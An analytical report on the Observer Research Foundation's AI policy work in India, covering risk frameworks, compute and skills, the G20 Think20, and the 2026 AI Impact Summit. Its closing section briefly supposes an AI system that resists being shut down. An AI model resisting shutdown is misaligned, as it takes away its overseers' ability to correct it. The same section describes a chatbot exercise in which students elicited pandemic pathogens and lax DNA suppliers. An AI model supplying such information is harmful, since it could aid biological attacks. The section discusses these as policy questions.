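An election deepfake shows how the framework might work. Suppose someone uses a commercial voice-cloning tool five days before a state election to fake a recording in which a candidate tells supporters that the vote has been cancelled. Officials would first have to choose who leads the response, since MeitY, the Election Commission and the police would all have a claim. They would rate the harm as likely and severe, and divide responsibility between the person who made the recording, the company that sold the tool and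 the platform that carried it. They would then check the companies against agreed standards, such as a label on synthetic audio and a deadline for removing it. If the platform did nothing, an industry body would intervene, followed by a regulator, which could eventually shut down the cloning service.

Five days is too short for all of this. The authors write that escalation depends on the severity of the risk, so perhaps a regulator could skip the early stages and order the platform to remove the recording at once, but they don't explain when it may do so. The EU's rules include a duty to label deepfakes. That duty would apply before any particular election, though a determined forger could ignore it.

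The framework suits a diagnostic tool better. A hospital could run a supervised trial of software that reads chest X-rays, then test it on patients in several states while auditors compared its errors for men and women. This would leave time to correct mistakes before hospitals across the country bought the software.

The largest gap is liability. Saran and colleagues ask whether the law should treat harmful AI as a defective product, as an agent acting for someone else, or as a new legal category, but do not choose. They also leave open who can order a shutdown and how a company could appeal. Anulekha Nandi and two colleagues partly fill this gap in *India’s AI Imperative*, where they call for a central AI regulator to enforce the rules and settle disputes, citing Spain's as an example.

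Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu took a narrower approach in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), written for Carnegie India. They interviewed 17 anonymous officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They wanted the government to connect every new rule to a specific market failure, such as harm to consumers or abuse of market power, and to deal with problems like deepfakes separately. They also wanted it to update the Information Technology Act, whose categories of "intermediary" and "publisher" may not fit companies that offer generative AI.

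In the election example, this would mean a rule on cloned voices and a clear legal status for the company that sold the tool. A legislator could turn that into a bill more easily than the framework in "Moving Horizons". ORF's framework may be better for risks nobody has listed yet, if someone first decides who runs it.

### Computing power, data and skills

ORF has been more specific about what India needs to build AI. In May 2024, Nandi and Yadav compared India's AIRAWAT supercomputer, which peaks at about 13 petaFLOPs, with a University of Texas machine that reached 23.5 and a Chinese one that reached 61.4. (One petaFLOP is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) The comparison understates the gap because the foreign figures came from a 2020 article. By 2024 the fastest American supercomputer exceeded 1,000 petaFLOPs.

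India also depended on foreign chips and cloud services. The government's incentives for chip manufacturing did not cover the advanced processors that companies use to train AI models. Private investors put $3.24 billion into Indian AI companies in 2022, compared with $13.4 billion in China and $47.4 billion in the United States. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing power, data, models and skills, had a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.2 billion).

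Data was another problem, because public bodies kept it in incompatible formats and startups often had to build their own datasets, which few investors would fund. Nandi and Yadav reported a shortage of 213,000 AI professionals, although AI skills were more common in India's workforce than in any other country's. Many of the best students left to do doctorates abroad. An estimated 16.2 million Indian workers would also need new skills as AI changed existing jobs.

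They recommended "collaborative self-reliance", by which they meant using foreign technology while building Indian alternatives. The government should:

- set common standards for its data;
- publish a timetable for moving to Indian technology;
- choose strategic areas for public investment;
- support open-source developers;
- improve research conditions so that talented people stay;
- set standards for managing AI risk and security.

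Most of this is sensible, but the authors don't cost the proposals or rank them, and 10,000 crore would not pay for everything. They cite an agreement between the American chipmaker Nvidia and Jio to develop an Indian language model as one example of a useful partnership, but don't mention there that Jio belongs to ORF's largest donor. Public support for domestic technology could help Jio, though it could equally help its Indian rivals.

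By 2025 the shortage of data and skills drew more criticism than the shortage of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the IndiaAI Mission had in practice concentrated on computing power and, to some extent, on models for Indian languages, and called for more attention to data, talent and research.

*AI for India* (Nandi, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2025) also covered companies' attempts to use AI, citing a survey of 500 Indian businesses by the industry association Nasscom. In the survey, 75% had no strategy beyond trial projects, only 18% had common data standards across the company, and 13% had staff dedicated to AI. The report put the gap between demand and supply for core AI development skills at 51%. Investors preferred products close to market, and early-stage funding fell by 37% in 2024.

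One of the report's proposals was for the government to favour Indian AI products when buying technology. This would give startups a first large customer and could get some of them past the trial stage. But it would not fix a buyer's disorganised data, and it could keep weak products on the market.

The IndiaAI Mission has made some progress on these problems. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, its data platform had more than 5,500 datasets, 251 models and about 11,000 registered users by December 2025. The mission had chosen 12 teams from over 500 proposals to build Indian models, and its student support covered 500 doctoral fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These 13,500 people equal about 6% of the shortage that Nandi and Yadav reported in 2024.

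Ishita Deshmukh (2026) wrote on ORF's website in May that Indian policy still put computing capacity ahead of getting AI into use, and that most AI startups remained stuck at the pilot stage. Deshmukh proposed edge AI, which runs on or near the user's device instead of in a distant data centre.

### Evidence of influence

Two of ORF's ideas from the Tech Huddle resemble rules that MeitY issued a few months later. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing certain AI models, which is close to the licensing that Sharma and colleagues recommended. After sharp criticism it dropped the requirement, but told companies to label AI-generated content and add metadata to make it traceable. The Tech Huddle report had also recommended watermarks.

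The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the permission rule came from another agency, not MeitY. Labels and watermarks were common proposals worldwide by then, and India had already seen a series of celebrity deepfakes. "Moving Horizons" came out three months after the advisories, so it cannot have shaped them.

ORF could have influenced the AI governance guidelines, which a government subcommittee was drafting in 2024. The draft called for a mix of existing laws and technical tools, and assigned different responsibilities to developers, deployers and users. It also proposed an interministerial committee, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents. The final guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025, still relied on existing laws and did not propose a separate AI act.

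"Moving Horizons" shares some points with this approach, especially the preference for self-regulation at first. But Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India should encourage self-regulation for now and did not yet need a comprehensive AI law, so the subcommittee could have reached the same position without reading anything from ORF.

ORF seems to have moved towards the government's position on who should oversee AI. In January 2025 Nandi and her co-authors wanted a central AI regulator. That September, in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, Nandi (2025) supported the interministerial committee proposed in the government's draft. She added a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, with common standards and a legal definition of their liability. She noted that auditors could use a fairness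 standard India's telecoms department had already produced. The auditing profession is one of ORF's more practical proposals, because a policy that relies on existing laws and technical checks needs people who can carry out the checks.

A citation in an official document, a seat on a drafting committee or an acknowledgement from a minister would be stronger evidence of influence. ORF had something similar in 2014, when the government invited it to join the working group on internet governance. For AI, ORF can more easily point to its own activity than to such evidence. It held events in different parts of the world between August 2025 and January 2026, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit (Observer Research Foundation, 2026). Its researchers could present their ideas there to people involved in the summit, but the events are not evidence that any official changed a policy as a result.

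## ORF on AI in world politics, from the G20 in 2023 to the end of 2026

ORF tells foreign audiences that India will gain more from getting digital technology to hundreds of millions of people than from racing to build the most advanced version. It applied this argument to identity and payment systems in 2023 and was applying it to AI by the end of 2026.

### Think20 and digital public infrastructure

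The country chairing the G20 also runs Think20 (T20), the G20's forum for think tanks, and in 2023 that was India. ORF served as the T20 secretariat, which its annual report called an additional responsibility (Observer Research Foundation, 2023). Samir Saran chaired the secretariat and belonged to the core group (T20 India, 2024). A secretariat can influence meetings and drafts, but ORF did not have full control over the recommendations. Seven task forces supplied them, on subjects that followed the Indian government's priorities for the year, and T20 India had 131 members from 125 institutions.

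ORF probably had its greatest influence on the digital task force. T20 India (2023) lists the task force's chair as "Anirban Sharma", almost certainly Anirban Sarma, who now directs ORF's Centre for Digital Societies. The task force dealt with digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that governments and companies build services on.

T20 India's *Think20 India Communiqué* (2023), dated 31 July, called on the G20 to set up a working group on digital public infrastructure (DPI), where members would share designs, coordinate standards and assess the risks of introducing such systems quickly. It also called for DPI that would prevent monopolies and protect personal data, partly through "techno-legal" methods. T20 India (2022) explained in the task force's statement that, under this approach, laws set the principles and technical protocols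 enforce them in real time. For example, a payment system might refuse to release a customer's records without the customer's consent, rather than leaving a regulator to punish the company months later.

T20 India hardly mentioned AI in its communiqué, although ChatGPT had been public for eight months. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only once, in the name of a Council of Europe committee.

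The G20's leaders said more about AI than the think tanks wanted, but did less about digital public infrastructure (DPI). They promised further talks on international AI governance, according to Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI, inclusive digital public infra*. On DPI, they welcomed a voluntary framework and India's plan for an online repository of members' systems. The headings of their declaration, which the G20 Research Group publishes, include a new working group on women's empowerment but none on DPI.

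ORF can claim only a small part of the credit for the framework. Rudra Chaudhuri, then at Carnegie India, wrote on 1 September in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) that few people had thought agreement possible seven months earlier. Governments had therefore reached a consensus within about a month of the communiqué, so they must have started negotiating before it came out.

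### Saran's view of technology and power

Saran and Sarma developed a broader theory in their 2025 book, *GeoTechnoGraphy*. They argue that technology has changed how territory matters without making it matter less. People still fight over land, but the internet lets them join "cloud societies", online communities that have roots in particular places and attract supporters elsewhere, so a local conflict can set off protests on several continents.

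A few large companies own the channels these communities use. CEBRI's *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review from a Brazilian foreign policy institute, argues that the companies' algorithms select what each user sees and sort people into groups that each believe their own version of events. It says the companies also collect enough data to let politicians play on voters' emotions, and cites the victories of Donald Trump in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in 2018. It calls for governments to regulate the companies and to build shared infrastructure that smaller businesses can use too. India's DPI is its main example of how to do this.

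The elections are the weakest part of this argument. Both candidates used social media well, but that does not show how many votes the algorithms changed. CEBRI's reviewer objects that the technology companies owe much of their power to governments that funded them and created the conditions for their growth. On this view, the real contest is between states, and regulating a company will not remove the advantage of the country behind it. Qadri, in *An ‘Unputdownable’ Guide to Digital Power*, liked the book very much but questioned its debt to Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who expected future conflicts to be between civilisations.

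Saran discussed what this means for India in an interview with the Asia Media Centre in December 2025. He said the rise of China and the growing power of non-state groups, from technology platforms to militias, have remade this century. He thinks India can become the first "development superpower", gaining a global role by solving everyday problems such as hunger, illiteracy and poor health care. It would not need to lead in military power, intellectual property or science.

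Under this method, the state builds and owns the basic systems for identity, payments and records, and private companies compete to offer services on top of them. Saran calls this development model "India's most important export". He expects it to appeal to countries that are wary of both American dominance and Chinese expansion, because India does not ask them to take its side.

This is an attractive offer for a poor country that wants a working payment system. It is less clear what India could offer a country that wants advanced AI, since India buys much of its own computing hardware abroad. Indian companies could also dominate the model's private layer. Saran's examples of its success include cheap mobile data, which Reliance's Jio sells. A government that owns the identity and payment systems also gains power over its citizens, and a theory about who controls digital networks should cover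 that power as fully as it covers Silicon Valley's.

### India between the United States and China

ORF writers treat the American lead in AI as real but vulnerable. In *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'*, Rahul Batra (2025) wrote that the United States was ahead but that China had steadily narrowed the gap. His main evidence was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese startup released in January 2025 for others to use and adapt, at a fraction of the usual cost. He thought it mattered because it put a powerful model within reach of those who could not afford one before. A good model that anyone can download makes it less of a disadvantage for India to be third in AI, behind the United States and China.

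Computer chips are harder to replace, and the United States can still refuse to supply them. A commentary from ORF America argued against wider American export controls on AI. It warned that the controls could reduce responsible AI governance to little more than an aspiration, and proposed that Washington trade computing power for cooperation. In return for advanced computing, a country might agree to buy less from China or lower its tariffs on American goods. American companies would gain customers, talent and data.

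That bargain is hard to reconcile with Saran's picture of a power that demands no alignment, because countries would have to align with Washington to get chips. India has since moved some way towards such alignment. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology initiative, and signed a statement on an AI partnership with the United States. According to the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore, the two agreements connected AI to chip supply chains, critical minerals, data centres and joint research.

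ORF's researchers also proposed a coalition of "tech middle powers", suggesting India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa, which would work with poorer countries on standards, supply chains and AI products. They argued that the United States controls advanced computing and China controls much of the supply of critical minerals, so either could limit what other countries build. Australia and Japan already belong to the Quad, a security partnership with India and the United States. But none of the five countries produces a leading AI model, so the coalition would keep buying from the United States and China, the countries it is meant to depend on less.

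ORF has concentrated on narrower projects with Europe. At a Spain–India forum in Barcelona in November 2025, participants proposed joint test environments for medical AI, linked to India's national digital health programme and the EU's planned system for sharing health data. They also wanted datasets from several populations, to make the software less biased. The plan would be easier to carry out than a five-nation coalition, and it would let an Indian developer test whether a diagnostic tool works on Spanish patients.

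### The AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth in the series of global AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. ORF and its partners held 22 events beforehand, 14 of them abroad, in places including Cairo, Geneva and Menlo Park, California. The Indian government was a partner in four of the events, through the foreign ministry or a diplomatic mission, and the Reliance Foundation was a partner in two.

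Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, turned the discussions into seven recommendations:

- govern AI through flexible rules suited to each use, with resilience and public trust as the aim;
- protect data locally, so that foreign companies do not extract it from the Global South (a loose term for developing countries);
- train more people, including doctors, farmers and officials who understand AI as well as their own field;
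- use India's large population to test applications and export those that work;
- build AI on open DPI;
- plan data centres together with energy and water supplies;
- form coalitions of middle powers and developing countries.

In the fourth recommendation, the most important for India's strategy, Yadav and colleagues wanted India to become the world's "use-case capital" and stay out of "a frontier model race it need not win". The use-case phrase was already in the government's plans for the summit, so ORF was supporting official policy here more than shaping it.

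The second and fourth recommendations are in some tension. A country that offers itself as a "living AI laboratory" will attract foreign companies that want to learn from its users. Unless India decides who keeps the data they collect, it could supply the data for products it then has to buy. DPI makes this risk more pressing, because ORF's speakers valued it partly as a source of well-organised data for AI. Yadav and colleagues call for consent rules and local data protection laws, but they do not explain how a farmer who needs a subsidy could realistically refuse consent.

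Inclusion was a separate theme in the report. At a meeting on women's health in Delhi in November 2025, officials, hospital leaders and heads of foundations asked for medical datasets that record women's conditions properly, gender indicators in digital health systems, and AI training for frontline health workers. An event in Kolkata covered simple AI tools for schools that have little equipment. In 2023 T20 India had gone further in one respect, by proposing to give women digital assets directly as well as teach them to use them. None of the seven recommendations for the summit mentions women, so a government official who read only those would miss the health proposals, which were among the most specific to come out of the 22 events.

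Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) assessed the summit's results two months later in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, written for Carnegie India. Measured against ORF's aims, the results they describe are mixed.

| What ORF's events or report proposed | What happened at the summit |
|---|---|
| Exchanges between countries on practical uses of AI | Launch of the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses |
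| A fund for AI in more languages | A promise by 13 AI developers to strengthen testing in under-represented languages |
| A global fund for AI infrastructure | A voluntary charter on access to AI resources, with 25 countries and organisations behind it |
| Energy and water planning for data centres | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI |
| A coalition of middle powers | India's entry into the American-led Pax Silica |

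Participants in ORF's events had asked for money, but the summit mostly produced voluntary promises. The large sums came from private investors. The Wire's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported that Reliance pledged about $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and that the Adani Group, another Indian conglomerate, pledged $100 billion by 2035.

Singh and colleagues were fairly positive about the summit. Ninety-two countries endorsed the final declaration, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain. The last two had refused to sign the previous year's statement in Paris. But the declaration did not contain the word "safety", whereas the equivalent documents had referred to AI safety 15 times at Bletchley Park in 2023, 14 times in Seoul and 6 times in Paris. Yadav and colleagues had expected safety and governance to remain important. The summit's less prominent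 work still covered safety, with one working group proposing a shared repository of safety tests for the Global South.

Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* took a harsher view. It described a clear shift, continuing from Paris, from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. People who work on AI ethics and safety increasingly met at side events. The two assessments largely agree on what happened but differ over whether wide agreement on a voluntary text about development is worth more than narrower agreement on risk. Broad support is weaker evidence of success than Carnegie India suggests, because a government gives up very little by signing a document with no binding duties.

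ORF does not seem to have published a comparable verdict. Ishita Deshmukh came closest three months later, when she complained about the priority given to computing capacity. If she was right, India had told other countries to concentrate on deployment before doing so itself.

### The case for diffusion

In an interview during Carnegie India's technology summit on 4 December 2026, Rudra Chaudhuri, by then a vice-president of ORF, made the argument by comparing AI models to engines. The United States and China are trying to build the best engine, he said, but an engine is of little use without roads. He said India's opportunity is diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use by farmers, teachers and companies. Webindia123 published the interview in *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption*.

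The argument depends on Chaudhuri's prediction: "At some level, models will be commoditised, whether it's Chinese, French, or American." If buyers can choose among many models of similar quality, the company or country that makes a model earns little from it. Those who know how to use it in a clinic or a bank earn more, and India, with its huge and varied population, gets more practice at this than almost any other country.

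For many purposes this is already plausible. The best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading American ones. An app that advises farmers in Marathi on when to spray crops needs accurate local data and a phone connection, and would gain little from a model that can prove theorems.

The prediction is much weaker for the most capable models. They come from a few American companies, and Washington has shown that it can cut off access to them, which no single government could do with a true commodity. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to the American legal site Lawfare. OpenAI at first limited the release of another model at the government's request. An Indian hospital or bank that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have needed a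 substitute for nearly three weeks.

India could protect itself by running downloadable models on its own machines, but these would be somewhat weaker. The difference would matter little for crop advice but could matter a great deal in scientific research or in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the better model. If the leading companies use their best models to build the next ones, their lead could grow.

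The roads are not entirely Indian either, because India has to import graphics processors, the chips that run AI. Singh and colleagues report that the government aims to have 100,000 of them by the end of 2026. One essay in their collection proposes that India reduce the risk of being cut off by finding bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and becoming good enough at that work that other countries need it. This fits well with Chaudhuri's argument and addresses a weakness in it, because a country that others depend on is harder to cut off.

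Chaudhuri spoke about what India will do, but the evidence on what it is doing now is less encouraging. Most businesses in the Nasscom survey that ORF cited in 2025 had not planned beyond trials. India's large population gives it many possible users, but they still need usable data, trained staff and software that saves them money. Figures on how many farmers or teachers regularly use an AI service, and what they gain from it, would strengthen Chaudhuri's case.

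Reliance has an interest in this argument, since its $110 billion is for the kind of infrastructure Chaudhuri calls roads. The Indian government and several American companies that want Indian customers like it too.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

ORF has published work on terrorists and states misusing AI, but very little on AI systems that escape human control. Web searches for ORF's name with "frontier AI", "superintelligence", "existential risk", "AI safety institute" and "loss of control" found no ORF paper mainly about that danger. Such searches can miss papers, and ORF's web page on AI listed 314 items in January 2026. The 28 newest covered subjects such as elections, water use, terrorism, military targeting and workers' skills, and none of their titles referred to superintelligence or loss of control.

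ORF's most detailed work on catastrophic risk is about biological weapons. Ramakrishnan (2024), in *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, concluded that the AI of the time was unlikely to lead to such weapons. Chatbots had made technical information quicker to find. In one exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got a chatbot to name four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and DNA suppliers unlikely to check orders. But the laboratory work still takes expensive equipment and skills learned by trial and error, and a novice can't tell when the chatbot has made something up.

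Lakshmy Ramakrishnan also considered motive. She thought that the separatist groups that pose the greatest terrorist threat in India want public support and recognition, and would lose both by releasing a disease. She also thought governments were unlikely to use biological weapons because so many have signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This argument is less convincing because, as she notes elsewhere in the brief, the treaty has no system for checking that its members comply.

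Her proposals were more cautious than her view of the threat. She wanted India to:

- have experts play the part of attackers, to see how much help AI models give them;
- require companies that make DNA to screen their orders;
- restrict some biological data and have models refuse dangerous requests;
- set up AI safety institutes that include biosecurity in their work.

Ramakrishnan also suggested that governments publicise how difficult biological weapons are to make. American intelligence had found that official warnings about how cheap and easy they were helped to interest al-Qaeda in them. Her suggestion is sensible as long as the weapons remain difficult to make. She was judging the models of 2024, and if later ones give much better practical help, the message could leave officials unprepared without deterring anyone. Repeated tests, which she also recommended, would show when the message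 had to change.

A safety institute was under discussion in Delhi when Ramakrishnan wrote. Three months earlier, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment had outlined a possible Indian institute, after discussions with people in industry, government and civil society who wanted to put safety first. Ramakrishnan came closest to the problem of control when she quoted a United Nations report's warning that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully. She used the warning to argue for rules against misuse and did not discuss what an uncontrolled system might do.

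Yadav and colleagues, reporting on ORF's events, took a different approach to safety. They noted that no universal "gold standards" exist and favoured checking AI separately for each use. That is a good way to find out whether a medical tool misreads X-rays, but it would not catch the danger that worried Ramakrishnan, because a chatbot sold to help students can also answer questions about pathogens. Her safeguards apply to the model itself and to the DNA supplier, whatever the product is for. Neither paper addresses the other, and ORF's authors have yet to debate the difference. "Moving Horizons" doesn't settle it either, because it includes shutting a system down as a final step but does not consider a system that resists.

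Other analysts in Delhi have written about the larger danger. Vivek Chadha, a retired colonel, wrote a brief on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) for the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses. Chadha (2026) warned that the outcome could be catastrophic and asked how to make such an uncertain future more predictable. The brief is dated 20 February 2026, the last scheduled day of the summit whose declaration did not use the word "safety".
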